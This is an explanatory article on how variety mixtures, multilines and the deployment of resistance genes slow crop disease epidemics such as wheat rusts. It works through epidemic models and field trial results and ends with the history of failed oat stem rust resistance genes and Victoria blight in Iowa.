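# Managed diversity in agriculture: variety mixtures, multilines and the deployment of resistance genes

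## How crop diseases spread and why uniform crops are exposed

Managed diversity in agriculture is the deliberate use of genetic differences among crop plants to limit disease damage. Most large farms instead sow a whole field with one variety, a named, cultivated type of a crop, and their neighbors may well sow the same one. In wheat, barley, oats and rice, a modern variety is usually a pure line, meaning that its ancestors fertilized themselves for so many generations that every plant now carries nearly the same genes. Wolfe, in *Variety Mixtures in Theory and Practice*, a booklet from the European research network COST Action 817, dates the dominance of such monoculture in industrialized farming to the last hundred years or so.

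Plant pathologists call a field or plot of a single variety a pure stand. It is easy to manage and often yields very well, but a pathogen (a fungus, bacterium or virus that causes disease) that can infect one plant can infect nearly all of them. The damage in a given year depends on how fast the disease multiplies.

### A leaf fungus through one season

Leaf rust, caused by the fungus *Puccinia triticina*, is the most common of the three rust diseases of wheat. Losses are usually below 10% of the grain but can reach 30% or more in bad years. *Wheat leaf rust caused by Puccinia triticina* (Bolton, Kolmer and Garvin, 2008) reports that Kansas lost 14% of its winter wheat yield to the disease in 2007.

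The fungus feeds only on living tissue, so it needs a green plant to survive between one crop and the next. That plant is usually volunteer wheat, which sprouts from spilled grain along roads and field edges and on fallow land. The FAO, the food and agriculture agency of the United Nations, describes volunteer wheat as the major source of inoculum (spores or other infectious material that starts or spreads a disease) wherever farmers sow wheat in autumn or winter.

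Wind carries a spore from a volunteer plant to a leaf in the new crop. To infect the leaf, the spore needs a film of water for three hours at about 20 °C, or twelve hours at 10 °C. It puts out a thin tube that grows across the leaf until it reaches a stoma, one of the pores through which the leaf exchanges gases. Tubes that don't reach a stoma within about a day die. The others form a pad over the pore, push a peg through it and branch out between the leaf cells, into which the fungus inserts small feeding organs. The damage is slight at first, and Bolton and colleagues report that less than 1% of the leaf's cells have died sixteen days after infection.

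In warm, steady weather, an orange rust pustule breaks through the leaf surface seven to ten days after a spore germinates. It can shed about 3,000 spores a day for three weeks or more if the leaf lives that long, or some 60,000 spores from one infection. Most settle close by, but a few travel hundreds of kilometers. Any spore that lands on a susceptible leaf with enough dew repeats the cycle. Cool nights lengthen the cycle, but two warm months still allow about six generations. Losses are worst when the rust reaches the flag leaf, the uppermost one, before the wheat flowers.

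Pathologists call a disease with many generations in a season polycyclic. Such a disease can start from an amount too small to notice when walking the field. For stripe rust, another wheat rust, the FAO cites Dutch work in which one pustule per hectare surviving the winter was enough to produce an epidemic, given a favorable spring. Flax wilt, caused by a soil fungus that enters through the roots, is different. In the simple model of such a disease, all infections come from the fungus already in the soil at sowing, so the damage depends on how much was there.

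### How fast an epidemic grows

The standard description of a polycyclic epidemic is the logistic equation:

dx/dt = r x (1 − x)

Here x is the proportion of plants or leaf tissue that is diseased, t is time in days, and r is the rate at which disease multiplies. The equation includes x because new infections come from existing ones, and (1 − x) because they need healthy tissue to land on. The curve climbs almost exponentially at first and flattens as healthy tissue runs out. The plant pathologist J. E. Vanderplank called r the "apparent infection rate" because observers count symptoms, which lag behind infections. The American Phytopathological Society's teaching pages follow his 1963 notation. The rate r combines the effects of the pathogen's aggressiveness, the plant's susceptibility and the weather, averaged over the epidemic.

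Solving the equation gives a straight line:

ln[x/(1 − x)] = ln[x₀/(1 − x₀)] + r t

where x₀ is the diseased proportion at the start. Suppose 0.1% of the leaf area is diseased. Then ln(0.001/0.999) is about −6.9. At 50% disease the left-hand side is zero, so the time to get there is 6.9 divided by r. The table adds a second starting level, a hundred times lower.

| Diseased at the start | Days to 50% at r = 0.2 a day | Days to 50% at r = 0.1 a day |
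|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35 | 69 |
| 0.001% | 58 | 115 |

Halving the rate of disease increase doubles the time an epidemic takes to reach a given severity. On day 35, when the faster epidemic has affected half the leaf area, the slower one has affected about 3%, and a crop that ripens soon after will have lost little. Removing 99% of the initial disease also helps, but at r = 0.2 it delays the epidemic by only 23 days.

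Rates of this size do occur. In a bean field with halo blight, a bacterial disease spread by rain splash, the share of infected plants rose from 1% on day 10 to 94% on day 70, and the American Phytopathological Society fits an r of 0.124 a day to the counts. It calculates that keeping the disease under 25% after a 90-day season would require seed clean enough to produce only about one infected plant in 280,000. Few growers could guarantee that, so anything that lowers r is valuable.

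The equation is better for comparing rates than for predicting an epidemic in a particular field. Real epidemics seldom pass 50%, and those that do usually don't follow a logistic curve exactly. The equation also treats every healthy leaf as equally easy for a spore to reach, which is wrong for rust, because most rust spores fall near the pustule they came from.

### Resistance genes, races and virulence

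Breeders have relied mainly on resistance genes to control the rusts. Each of these plant genes stops the pathogen strains that carry a matching gene. The American pathologist H. H. Flor worked out how the genes match in the 1940s and 1950s by studying inheritance in both flax and flax rust. According to a University of Edinburgh teaching page, he found that each resistance gene in the plant has a complementary gene in the fungus, called an avirulence gene. Pathologists call this the gene-for-gene relation. When both genes are present, the plant's cells detect the fungus and those at the point of contact soon die, leaving the rust nothing to feed on because it needs living tissue.

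| | Fungus carries the matching avirulence gene | Fungus has lost or altered it |
|---|---|---|
| **Plant carries the resistance gene** | No disease | Disease |
| **Plant lacks the resistance gene** | Disease | Disease |

Three of the four combinations end in disease. In the bottom row the plant has no means of detecting the fungus, so it makes no difference what the fungus carries. The top right-hand box is the one that troubles breeders. A fungus in that box has virulence, which in this field means the ability to infect plants that carry a given resistance gene. (In medicine the word usually refers to how severe a disease is.)

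A fungus can become virulent through a mutation that disables its avirulence gene, or changes the gene's product enough that the plant no longer detects it. The leaf rust spores that spread on wheat have two nuclei and so two copies of each gene, and one working copy is usually enough for the plant to detect the fungus. But Bolton and colleagues note that isolates from the field often already carry one altered copy, so they need only one more mutation to become virulent. Each pustule produces thousands of spores a day, so over millions of hectares such a mutation is a realistic possibility.

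Wheat does not follow Flor's scheme exactly. For some leaf rust resistance genes, the fungus has two avirulence genes instead of one, and other fungal genes can suppress the effect of an avirulence gene. These exceptions make it more complicated to match resistance genes with avirulence genes, but the logic of the table still applies.

A race is a pathogen strain defined by the resistance genes it can overcome. Pathologists in the United States identify races by infecting a set of 20 wheat lines that carry known resistance genes and noting which lines rust. Twenty yes-or-no results can distinguish over a million possible races. Surveys find up to 70 races a year in the United States, 30 to 50 in France and 10 to 15 in Australia.

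The logistic equation gives a rough idea of what one resistance gene does for a crop. If the plants can detect 99% of the spores that blow in, the epidemic starts from the remaining 1%, which at r = 0.2 delays it by the 23 days in the table. But those remaining spores belong to a virulent race that still multiplies at its full rate, and because it is the only race multiplying, it makes up a larger share of next year's inoculum. Once nearly all the inoculum is virulent, the gene no longer delays the epidemic. This pattern of wide planting followed by failure is common and is called boom and bust.

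Partial resistance lowers the rate of infection by all or most races without stopping it, typically by lengthening the time before new spores appear or by reducing their number. Adult wheat plants that carry the well-studied gene *Lr34* develop fewer and smaller pustules on the flag leaf, without sudden cell death, and the response has been the same to every isolate of the fungus that researchers have tried. If such a gene cut r from 0.2 to 0.1, it would give the crop 34 more days in the example above, and a shift in the mix of races would not remove that gain. However, the plants still get some rust. Breeders and pathologists also call partial resistance slow rusting, horizontal resistance or quantitative resistance; *Harnessing genetic resistance to rusts in wheat and integrated rust management methods* treats these terms as synonyms.

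### Three levels of monoculture

If a pathogen race is defined by the resistance genes it can overcome, the number of varieties grown in a region is a poor measure of how exposed the region is. Wolfe distinguishes three levels at which a crop can be uniform.

Species monoculture is the growing of one crop over a large area, often year after year on the same land. It was already widespread in the American Corn Belt in the 1960s. Browning (1969), in *Disease Consequences of Intensive and Extensive Culture of Field Crops*, reported that corn covered about a third of Iowa and that farmers were giving up crop rotation, one of the oldest ways of depriving a pathogen of its host. In the same volume, the agronomist J. W. Pendleton was not worried, and pointed to plots at the University of Illinois that had grown corn for 93 years running and had never looked healthier. The plots were good evidence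 about diseases that build up in a particular field, but they had little bearing on a windborne race of a pathogen able to attack most of the country's corn. Such a race struck in 1970, the year after the volume came out.

Variety monoculture is the continuous use of one variety within the species. In Switzerland, according to Wolfe's booklet, the most popular wheat variety had held 60 to 70% of the wheat area for more than ten years. A pathogen in such a landscape meets the same plant nearly everywhere, so selection favors whatever strain does best on it. Corn plants within a hybrid were also becoming more alike. Growers had long planted double-cross hybrids, which are bred from four parent lines and whose plants differ somewhat from one another. By 1969, Browning noted, they were switching to single crosses, which come from two parent lines and whose plants are far more alike.

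Resistance monoculture is harder to spot. Two varieties may differ in height, ripening date, grain quality and name but carry the same resistance gene, so a race of the pathogen that overcomes the gene can infect both. Wolfe gives the example of barley in East Germany in the 1980s, where growers combined many varieties, but many of these turned out to share mildew resistance genes. The diversity that helps against a disease is functional diversity, meaning differences between plants that affect the pathogen.

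Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, pooled 102 studies of plants and animals. In experiments, genetically diverse crop stands had about 50% less disease than uniform ones, compared with a reduction of about 20% in other species. Surveys of wild populations showed no consistent relation between diversity and disease. The reduction in crops is large partly because breeders tend to rely on single genes of strong effect, and experimenters know beforehand what each variety resists, so they can combine varieties that differ. Simply growing more varieties across a region may not reduce disease as much. The crop average is also harder to judge because 47 of the 55 crop experiments did not report standard deviations.

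### What uniformity buys, and where diversity can go

Farmers have sound reasons for planting uniform crops. Breeders get high yields by selecting the best plants and multiplying them. Plants of the same height that ripen together suit a combine harvester, and Castro (2001) notes in *Cultivar Mixtures* that even quality makes a crop easier to sell and process. Specialization also pays, since a farmer with only a quarter or a third of the land in corn would, as Pendleton observed, struggle to justify buying a corn combine. Any scheme for adding diversity has to keep most of these gains, and the schemes differ mainly in where they add the diversity.

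Breeders can put diversity inside a single variety by producing a set of lines that look alike, ripen together and make the same flour but carry different resistance genes, then selling the blend as a multiline. This keeps the product uniform but takes a good deal of breeding work. A variety mixture puts the diversity inside the field by blending seed of existing varieties. Farmers can do this themselves at low cost and change the blend from year to year, though a miller or brewer may not want the mixed grain. In either kind of blend, many spores land on plants they cannot infect, which lowers r, the rate at which the epidemic grows.

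Diversity can also exist between fields. In gene deployment, planners choose which resistance genes farmers grow in each region and year, so that a pathogen race that multiplies on one region's crop cannot attack the crops it spreads to. According to the FAO, a single grower can get some of this benefit by sowing more than one variety, each with resistance that differs from that of the neighbors' crops. Gene banks preserve diversity in storage. They keep seed or living plant material, including old varieties and wild relatives, in which breeders can look for new resistance genes when a race has overcome the ones in use. Stored material does not protect crops already in the ground, and moving a gene from a stored plant into a variety that farmers will buy takes years.

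## How mixing plant types slows an epidemic

A rust spore that lands on a plant it cannot infect dies without producing new spores. This seldom happens in a pure stand of a susceptible variety, but in a field where half the plants carry an effective resistance gene, about half the spores are lost this way. Plant pathologists call this loss the dilution effect. According to *Use of Multiline Cultivars and Cultivar Mixtures for Disease Management* (Mundt, 2002), this effect often appears to be the main reason that multilines and variety mixtures have less disease. Mixing also works in other ways, for instance when healthy plants grow into the space that sick ones leave.

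### Dilution and Leonard's calculation

In 1969 K. J. Leonard, an American plant pathologist studying stem rust in mixed plantings of oats, worked out how much the wasted spores should matter. Garrett and Mundt (1999), in *Epidemiology in Mixed Host Populations*, treat his result as the classic model. They explain that it assumes the pathogen has only one race, some of the plants are susceptible to it and the rest are immune, and each spore is equally likely to land on any plant in the field.

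Suppose that in a pure stand of the susceptible variety each lesion (a spot of infected tissue) leads to R new lesions in one infection cycle. Disease that starts at x₀ then reaches x₀Rⁿ after n cycles. In a mixture where a share m of the plants is susceptible, only that share of the spores lands on a plant it can infect. Each lesion therefore leads to mR new ones, and disease on the susceptible plants reaches x₀(mR)ⁿ. Dividing the mixture's figure by the pure stand's gives

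disease in the mixture / disease in the pure stand = mⁿ

R cancels out, so in this model the benefit depends only on the susceptible share and the number of cycles.

| Susceptible share of plants | After 1 cycle | After 2 cycles | After 3 cycles | After 6 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.016 | 0.0002 |

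After three cycles, the susceptible plants in a half-and-half mixture should have an eighth as much disease as in a pure stand, and less than 2% as much after the six or so cycles that leaf rust can complete in two warm months. The first resistant plants added reduce disease the most, and replacing only a fifth of the susceptible plants halves it by the third cycle.

The same idea works for the epidemic rate r. Burdon and Chilvers (1977), in *Controlled environment experiments on epidemic rates of barley mildew in different mixtures*, grew small epidemics of barley powdery mildew in mixtures of barley and wheat, which this mildew does not infect. The equation that best described their results was

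r_m = r_s + c ln m

where r_s is the rate in a pure stand sown equally densely, r_m is the rate in the mixture and c is a constant. Because m is less than one, its logarithm is negative, and the rate drops by the same amount each time the susceptible share halves. Leonard's result takes this form too. If each cycle lasts g days, then n is t/g, and mⁿ equals e^((t/g) ln m), which makes c equal to 1/g.

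In the earlier example, a crop has 0.1% disease and an r of 0.2 a day. Assuming ten-day cycles, r drops to 0.13 if half the plants are susceptible, and those plants reach 50% disease on day 53 instead of day 35. If a quarter are susceptible, r drops to 0.06 and they reach 50% on day 113. *Rates of increase of barley mildew in mixed stands* reports that mildew in small field plots also increased faster the more barley the mixture contained.

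Burdon and Chilvers also tested whether resistant plants act as a barrier by catching spores that would otherwise have reached a susceptible leaf. This effect is separate from dilution, which would occur even if the resistant plants were missing, because susceptible plants would still be fewer and farther apart. Using suitable controls, they attributed most of the slowing to the lower density of barley and only a minor part to interception by the wheat. Extrapolating from their data, they thought the barrier might become significant if immune plants greatly outnumbered susceptible ones.

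### Induced resistance and compensation

Few practical mixtures contain an immune variety. Usually each variety is susceptible to some races of the pathogen and resistant to others, so each leaf receives both spores that can infect it and spores that cannot. When a plant detects and stops a spore, it speeds up its defenses around that point, which makes it harder for a virulent spore that lands there later to infect the plant. Pathologists call this induced resistance.

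De Vallavieille-Pope (2004), in *Management of disease resistance diversity of cultivars of a species*, shows how to separate the effect of dilution from the protection a plant gets from spores that cannot infect it. She describes wheat plots inoculated with two strains of yellow rust, also known as stripe rust, only one of which could infect the variety Slejpner. She and a colleague mixed one part Slejpner with two parts of another variety. In some plots this was Estica, which resisted both strains, so the strain harmless to Slejpner could not multiply there. In others it was Arcane, on which that strain multiplied freely. Slejpner was equally diluted in both mixtures, so any extra protection it got beside Arcane came from the harmless spores.

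In the field, the estimated contribution of induced resistance is 20 to 40% for yellow rust in wheat mixtures and 24% for powdery mildew in barley mixtures. Mundt reports that it accounted for about 30% of the total reduction in disease in one of the wheat studies. The protection seems to be mostly local, but computer simulations suggest that even local protection can slow an epidemic and that its contribution grows with each cycle. In barley mildew, induced resistance mattered more late in the season, when leaves were crowded enough for different races to occur on the same tissue.

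Differences in the rest of the plants' genes can also slow an epidemic. Wolfe and colleagues compared two kinds of barley mixture, one whose varieties shared resistance genes and one whose varieties did not. They estimated that other genetic differences between the varieties reduced mildew by a further 33%. One likely reason is that the fungus adapts to the variety it grows on and does less well when its spores land on another.

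In compensation, a resistant cereal plant beside a stunted one can grow more side shoots, called tillers. This recovers some of the lost yield and can also lower average disease, because a larger share of the field's leaves is then resistant. Finckh and Mundt (1992), in *Plant competition and disease in genetically diverse wheat populations*, counted seed heads and scored yellow rust separately for each wheat variety in their mixtures. The share of susceptible plants explained up to 67% of the variation in disease, and competition between the plants also affected it. In some mixtures, the resistant variety's extra tillers accounted for much of the reduction in disease. Occasionally the susceptible variety was the stronger competitor, and overall disease increased.

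When Akanda and Mundt later grew some of the same mixtures with a different set of races, so that each variety was susceptible to at least one, tillering made almost no difference to disease. Compensation seems to lower disease mainly when one variety stays healthy throughout. Compensation can also protect yield where disease does not decline. In American trials of soybeans with a soilborne root disease, mixtures yielded as much as the resistant line alone at four of six sites, although the susceptible plants in them lost up to 35%.

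### When healthy leaves run out

Leonard's model assumes that disease can keep multiplying at the same rate, which is reasonable while most leaves are healthy. The logistic equation is more realistic once much of the crop is diseased, and it predicts a smaller benefit from mixing. Alexander and colleagues grew wheat plots with 40% susceptible and 60% resistant plants and exposed them to stem rust. The exponential model predicted a 75% reduction in disease, equivalent to about one and a half cycles at m = 0.4. The logistic equation predicted 26%, which was very close to the reduction in the field.

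The earlier example shows why. The table uses the logistic equation to compare a pure stand with r = 0.2 and the susceptible plants of a half-and-half mixture with r = 0.13, both starting from 0.1% disease.

| Day | Disease in the pure stand | Disease on susceptible plants in the mixture | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 52% | 9% | 83% |
| 50 | 96% | 41% | 57% |
| 60 | 99% | 72% | 28% |

Disease in the pure stand slows as healthy tissue runs out, while disease in the mixture keeps climbing and catches up. The same mixture can therefore appear very effective or only modestly effective, depending on when disease is scored. Stem rust is a hard case because it usually arrives late, has fairly long cycles and then builds up quickly, leaving little time for a difference between the stands to accumulate. Garrett and Mundt expect most field results to fall between the exponential and logistic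 predictions, since weather unfavorable to the fungus often interrupts an epidemic and gives the crop time to grow new leaves.

It is hard to say whether mixtures do better in bad disease years, because that should depend on why the epidemic is severe. A mixture should do better if the epidemic started early and went through many cycles, but worse if it quickly exhausted the healthy tissue or if many spores arrived from elsewhere.

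### Plant size, spore spread and lesion growth

Spores scatter unevenly, and many land back on the plant that produced them. Since they can always infect that plant, dilution does not reduce this self-infection, or autoinfection. If a share a of the spores stays on the parent plant and the rest scatter evenly, the disease ratio is multiplied each cycle by m + (1 − m)a instead of m. With half the plants susceptible (m = 0.5) and 30% of spores staying on the parent plant (a = 0.3), the mixture has 27% as much disease as a pure stand after three cycles, more than twice what Leonard's formula gives.

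Self-infection increases with the size of the patch that one type of plant occupies. Mundt and others call the area of this patch the genotype unit area. In a random mixture the unit is a single plant, and in a field sown in alternating rows it is a row. Mundt and Leonard (1985), in *Effect of Host Genotype Unit Area on Epidemic Development of Crown Rust*, tested its importance in oats. They grew plots of 25% susceptible and 75% immune plants, either fully mixed or in randomly arranged blocks, each grown from 200 seeds of one type. When the rust started from one point, both arrangements slowed it by fairly similar amounts. When the same amount of rust started all over the plot, the full mixture greatly reduced the disease and the blocks did not, because each susceptible block was infected from the start and behaved like a small pure stand.

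A computer model of the same disease reproduced this pattern as the unit area increased from 0.0025 to 0.56 square meters (Mundt, Leonard and colleagues, 1986, *Computerized Simulation of Crown Rust Epidemics*). Later theory suggested that the number of units may matter more than their size, so large units could still give substantial control if there are enough of them. The idea is relevant to gene deployment between fields, where each unit is a whole field, but it is hard to test.

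Two features of the pathogen also make mixing less effective. Rain-splashed spores mostly travel a short way, so a larger share of them lands on the parent plant or near neighbors than with windborne spores. And some lesions keep growing, spreading through a susceptible leaf without new spores having to infect it. Leaf rust lesions stay small, while yellow rust lesions expand along the leaf. Lannou, de Vallavieille-Pope and colleagues (1994), in *The efficacy of mixtures of susceptible and resistant hosts*, compared the two on wheat seedlings over two cycles. Yellow rust lesions were about 200 times larger, and mixing reduced leaf rust about twice as much as yellow rust. In a field study, the same wheat mixtures reduced both rusts about equally, but the researchers had chosen them for resistance to yellow rust, which would have favored control of that rust in the comparison.

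Garrett and Mundt listed the traits that should make a mixture effective and scored various crop diseases on them. A selection follows.

| Disease | Small plants | Spores spread widely | Small lesions | Short cycle | Strains specialized on certain varieties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat powdery mildew | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rice blast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wheat leaf rust | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
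| Wheat yellow rust | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Coffee rust | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Potato late blight | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Septoria tritici blotch of wheat | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The table gives a rough ranking at best, since nobody knows how much weight each trait deserves. Mixing can help even when the plants are large. In preliminary trials, growing Golden Delicious apples in rows alternating with two other varieties cut the incidence of scab, a fungal disease, by 59 to 95%, though not by enough for commercial growers to rely on. Even for powdery mildew of small grains, which has every favorable trait, Mundt cites reductions from 4% to 89%.

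### Spores from outside the plot

A mixture slows the multiplication of disease inside the field, but it cannot stop spores from blowing in, and if enough arrive, the disease can become severe without multiplying there. Mundt, Cowger and Garrett (2002), in *Relevance of integrated disease management to resistance durability*, report that a potato mixture reduced late blight by only 4% on average over three sites in Ecuador, where farmers grow potatoes all year and the air carries many late blight spores. At the site farthest from other potatoes, 15 km away, the reduction was 23%. In Oregon's Willamette Valley, where potato growing is more seasonal, it was 36% in each of two seasons. The sites also differed in other ways, so outside spores may not fully explain the differences in blight reduction.

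The Ecuador trials also combined the mixture with weekly fungicide. The fungicide alone reduced disease to 35% of the untreated level, and adding the mixture brought it down to 24%, a further cut of almost a third. The mixture alone reduced disease by only 3%. A practice that looks useless by itself may be worthwhile when combined with another that keeps the number of spores down.

Field experiments create the same problem. A trial needs a pure stand of the susceptible variety for comparison, and that plot produces more spores than any other. If it is a few meters from the mixture, its spores blow across and make the mixture look less effective. This plot interference also affects trials of fungicides and partial resistance, but less severely, because those treatments often also slow the fungus after it has infected the leaf. Experimenters worsen the problem when they inoculate plots heavily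 or plant infected "spreader" rows to make sure disease develops, because the fungus then goes through fewer cycles before healthy tissue runs out.

Two trials of clone mixtures in fast-growing trees, exposed to closely related rust fungi, gave very different results. Willow mixtures of five or six clones, grown in plots of at least half a hectare and infected naturally, had at least 50% less rust. A three-clone poplar mixture, grown in plots of 2.8 by 3 meters and heavily inoculated, had at most 10% less for most of the season. The clones also differed, so plot design may not explain the whole gap. For rice blast, Garrett and Mundt contrast an average reduction of 50% in small-plot studies with 92 to 95% in the large Chinese field experiment in Yunnan, whose design kept interference between plots low.

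Field size may also matter because disease can spread faster as it advances. When Mundt and a colleague followed wheat yellow rust out to 33 meters, the disease front sped up, and it sped up more in the pure stand than in the mixture. Older theory held that the front moves at a constant speed, which would make a mixture's benefit the same in large and small fields. If the acceleration is general, small plots understate the benefit even without stray spores. Mixtures could also have a regional benefit, since a field receives fewer spores if its neighbors grow mixtures too. Mildew in East Germany declined as barley mixtures spread across the country, which fits this idea. Mundt cautions, however, that researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures, which could make large plantings look more effective than they are.

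### Diseases that fit the model poorly

Against some diseases, breeders have no immune variety to mix in, only varieties with varying degrees of partial resistance. If a spore succeeds on the more resistant variety z times as often as on the susceptible one, Garrett and Mundt give the disease in the mixture, relative to a pure stand of the susceptible variety, as approximately [m + (1 − m)z]ⁿ. With z = 0 this is Leonard's formula. With z = 0.5 and a half-and-half mixture, disease after three cycles is 42% of that in the susceptible pure stand. The more resistant variety grown alone would have 12.5%, so the two pure stands average 56%, and the mixture has 25% less disease than that. An immune partner would give a reduction of 87.5%.

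Mixing can increase disease if one variety is easier to infect and the other sheds more spores once infected, because the second then supplies spores to the first. In field trials of such mixtures with barley powdery mildew, barley scald and septoria tritici blotch of wheat, some mixtures had less disease than their pure stands in one year and more in another. Mundt suggests that the weather may have changed how the varieties' resistance worked.

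Septoria tritici blotch has most of the traits that make mixtures less effective. Rain splash spreads it, its lesions expand, and resistance to it is mostly partial. De Vallavieille-Pope reports that mixtures reduced this disease and a related blotch by 6 to 27%, compared with 40 to 80% for rusts and powdery mildew. One equal mixture of a susceptible and a moderately resistant variety did not slow septoria tritici blotch at all. Some splash-borne diseases are exceptions, and researchers have seldom isolated the effect of splash, because splash-borne pathogens also tend to be less specialized on particular varieties.

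The behavior of the insects that carry a virus can matter as much as where they land. Power found that an equal mixture of susceptible and resistant oats reduced yellow dwarf, a virus disease, to about the level of the resistant variety in all three years of her trials. Aphids in the mixture moved more and spent less time on each plant, and an aphid must feed for several hours to pass on the virus. The same movement could spread a disease if the insect needs only a brief feed to transmit the pathogen.

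### Proportions and healthy neighbors

Most trials have used equal parts of each variety. Newton and Skelsey (2023), in *Understanding the effect of component proportions on disease control*, tested three pairs of spring barley varieties near Dundee, Scotland, against rhynchosporium, a splash-borne disease also known as scald. They sowed each pair in proportions from 95:5 to 5:95, alongside pure stands of each variety. Disease in the mixtures ranged from 8% above the weighted average of the pure stands to 69% below it. The average reduction was 25% at 95:5, 35% at 90:10 and 49% at 80:20, and peaked at 58% at 65:35.

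These are large effects for so little of the second variety. By Leonard's formula, 5% of immune plants would need between five and six cycles to cut disease by 25%, and the epidemic in this trial began late. Newton and Skelsey explain the curve with a model in which the distance between plants of the same variety limits how fast the disease spreads. The model fitted well, but they estimated its parameters from the same data, so the fit is not an independent test. The plots were only about 1.5 meters wide. If the result holds up, a farmer could plant most of a field with the variety a maltster wants and still get much of the protection.

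The mixing proportion that works best against one disease may not suit another. *Mix and manage*, a study of wheat mixtures with severe blast, found that a mixture of one part of the Bangladeshi variety BARI Gom 30 to two parts of BARI Gom 33 had less blast than the other mixtures in the trial. On average, though, mixing tended to increase the symptoms of another leaf disease.

Plants can also change one another's resistance without spores passing between them. *Plant neighbour-modulated susceptibility to pathogens in intraspecific mixtures* reported that a durum wheat variety had 30% fewer leaf rust lesions beside one particular other variety than beside its own. A rice variety had 32% fewer blast lesions beside a suitable neighbor. Induced resistance does not explain this, because the neighbors did not need to be infected.

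Pélissier, Ballini and colleagues (2023), in *The genetic identity of neighboring plants in intraspecific mixtures modulates disease susceptibility*, tested whether a plant's neighbor affects its susceptibility to disease. They grew 201 pairs of rice or durum wheat lines, each pair together in a pot, inoculated the plants and scored the disease before it could spread between them. In 23 pairs (11%), at least one plant's susceptibility depended significantly on its neighbor. All ten significant wheat pairs had less disease, by up to 88%. Of the thirteen significant rice pairs, eleven had more blast, by up to 67%, and two had less.

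Mixing rice varieties usually reduces blast in the field, by 20 to 94% in the studies that Pélissier and colleagues cite. If the same neighbor effects occur in the field, dilution must outweigh them, and avoiding pairs with harmful neighbor effects could improve control further. But for durum wheat and septoria tritici blotch, they cite evidence that interactions between neighbors could cancel most of the benefit of mixing. Mathieu, Ducasse and colleagues (2025), in *Plant-plant interactions in wheat mixtures modulate mean and variance of susceptibility*, found that neighbors affect both the average and the variance of plants' susceptibility to this disease.

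Choosing good neighbors still depends largely on trial and error. In the 201 pairs, neither the neighbor's own susceptibility nor the genetic distance between the two lines predicted the outcome. The effects were generally weaker among modern elite varieties than among lines that had not undergone modern selection. Pélissier and colleagues suspect that breeders may have bred out some of the effect by selecting plants in pure stands.

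## Resistance genes that failed after wide planting, and the search for lasting ones

Oat stem rust in the United States went through several boom-and-bust cycles in 25 years, and pathologists kept good records of each. *Puccinia graminis*, the fungus that causes the disease, is related to the leaf rust fungus but mainly attacks stems. USDA's *Identifying Races of Puccinia graminis f. sp. avenae* (1970) compares the races found in 13,939 rust samples from 1923 to 1967 with the resistance genes in the oats farmers were growing.

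### Oat stem rust, 1923 to 1967

For almost twenty years the stem rust fungus population hardly changed, and most samples belonged to race 2 or the closely related race 5. Then, in 1942, farmers in six north-central states began switching to new varieties such as Boone, Tama and Vicland, most of which came from crosses between two older oats, Victoria and Richland. Victoria contributed resistance to crown rust, a leaf disease, and Richland contributed *Pg-2* (gene A in the older literature), which stops races 2 and 5 of stem rust but not race 8. Iowa farmers had already been growing Richland, but the gene now covered far more land. Race 8 became widespread for the first time in 1943. By 1945 Victoria-Richland varieties took up about 92% of Iowa's oat land, according to Browning, and in 1946 races 8 and 10, which can both infect them, made up 45% of the stem rust samples identified nationally.

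The next varieties came from crosses with an oat called Bond and carried *Pg-1*, which stops races 8 and 10 but not race 7. Their share of Iowa's oat land rose from 0.05% in 1945 to 98% in 1949. One of them, Clinton, covered 75% of the country's oat area in 1950, the year race 7 first became widespread. By 1953 race 7 made up more than 80% of samples.

| Resistance gene | When breeders or farmers took it up | Race that overcame it | When that race appeared or spread |
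|---|---|---|---|
| *Pg-2* | Widely grown from 1942 | 8 | Widespread in 1943 |
| *Pg-1* | Widely grown from about 1948 | 7 | Widespread in 1950 |
| *Pg-4* | In commercial varieties from about 1956 | 7A | Widespread in 1954 |
| *pg-8* | Reported as a new source in 1958 | 6F | 70% of samples in 1963 |
| *pg-9* | Shown to stop race 6F in 1965 | 6AFH | First collected in 1965 |

The later genes had hardly any period of success. Race 7A was common two years before *Pg-4* became a regular part of American varieties. When researchers retested samples they had stored between 1957 and 1960, they found that some were race 6F, which they had missed because none of their test plants carried *pg-8*. Commercial oats at the time relied mainly on *Pg-4*, supplemented by *Pg-1* or *Pg-2*, so planting of *pg-8* can't explain the rise of this race. It more likely spread because it could also overcome *Pg-1*,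 *Pg-2* and *Pg-3*. Rust reproduces clonally on oats, so virulence that gives no current advantage can spread along with virulence that does.

Race 6AFH, which a collector found near barberry bushes in Pennsylvania, overcame six resistance genes. Stem rust reproduces sexually on barberry, where two strains can combine their virulence. The race turned up in three more states in 1966 and in none in 1967, so not every complex race takes over. But *Oat Rusts in the United States in 2001* shows that the predominant stem rust race that year could still overcome five of those six genes.

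### The epidemic of 1953

A virulent race does little harm until the weather suits it. Race 7 of stem rust was already common in 1951 and 1952, yet Iowa lost only a trace of its oats to the disease in those years. Sherf (1954), in *The 1953 Crown and Stem Rust Epidemic of Oats in Iowa*, describes the conditions behind the epidemic. Bond-derived varieties stood on 90% of the state's oat land, and races that could infect them were common in both stem rust and crown rust. Steady south winds brought spores from Texas and Oklahoma in mid-May. June was warm and wet, and at Ames dew wet the leaves for 220 hours between June 1 and July 15.

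College pathologists and agronomists estimated that crown rust took 30% of the potential crop and stem rust 10%. The harvest came to 26 bushels an acre, a quarter below the ten-year average. Some farmers in southern Iowa gave up on grain in early July and cut the crop for hay. A few varieties with different resistance, such as Andrew and Ajax, did better, but they grew on too little land to change the state's harvest much.

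### Victoria blight

The Victoria oats had already gone by then, mainly because of another disease, Victoria blight. *Bipolaris victoriae (Victoria blight of oats)* describes the disease as almost unknown before 1944. The fungus that causes it, then named *Helminthosporium victoriae*, damaged only oats with Victoria's resistance to crown rust. Browning puts Iowa's losses at 5% in 1945, 25% in 1946, 32% in 1947 and 1% in 1948, when few Victoria oats were left. Murphy (1946), in *That New Oat Disease*, told farmers that the 1946 season had been right for a record crop, but the blight had held it to an average one and halved yields in some fields.

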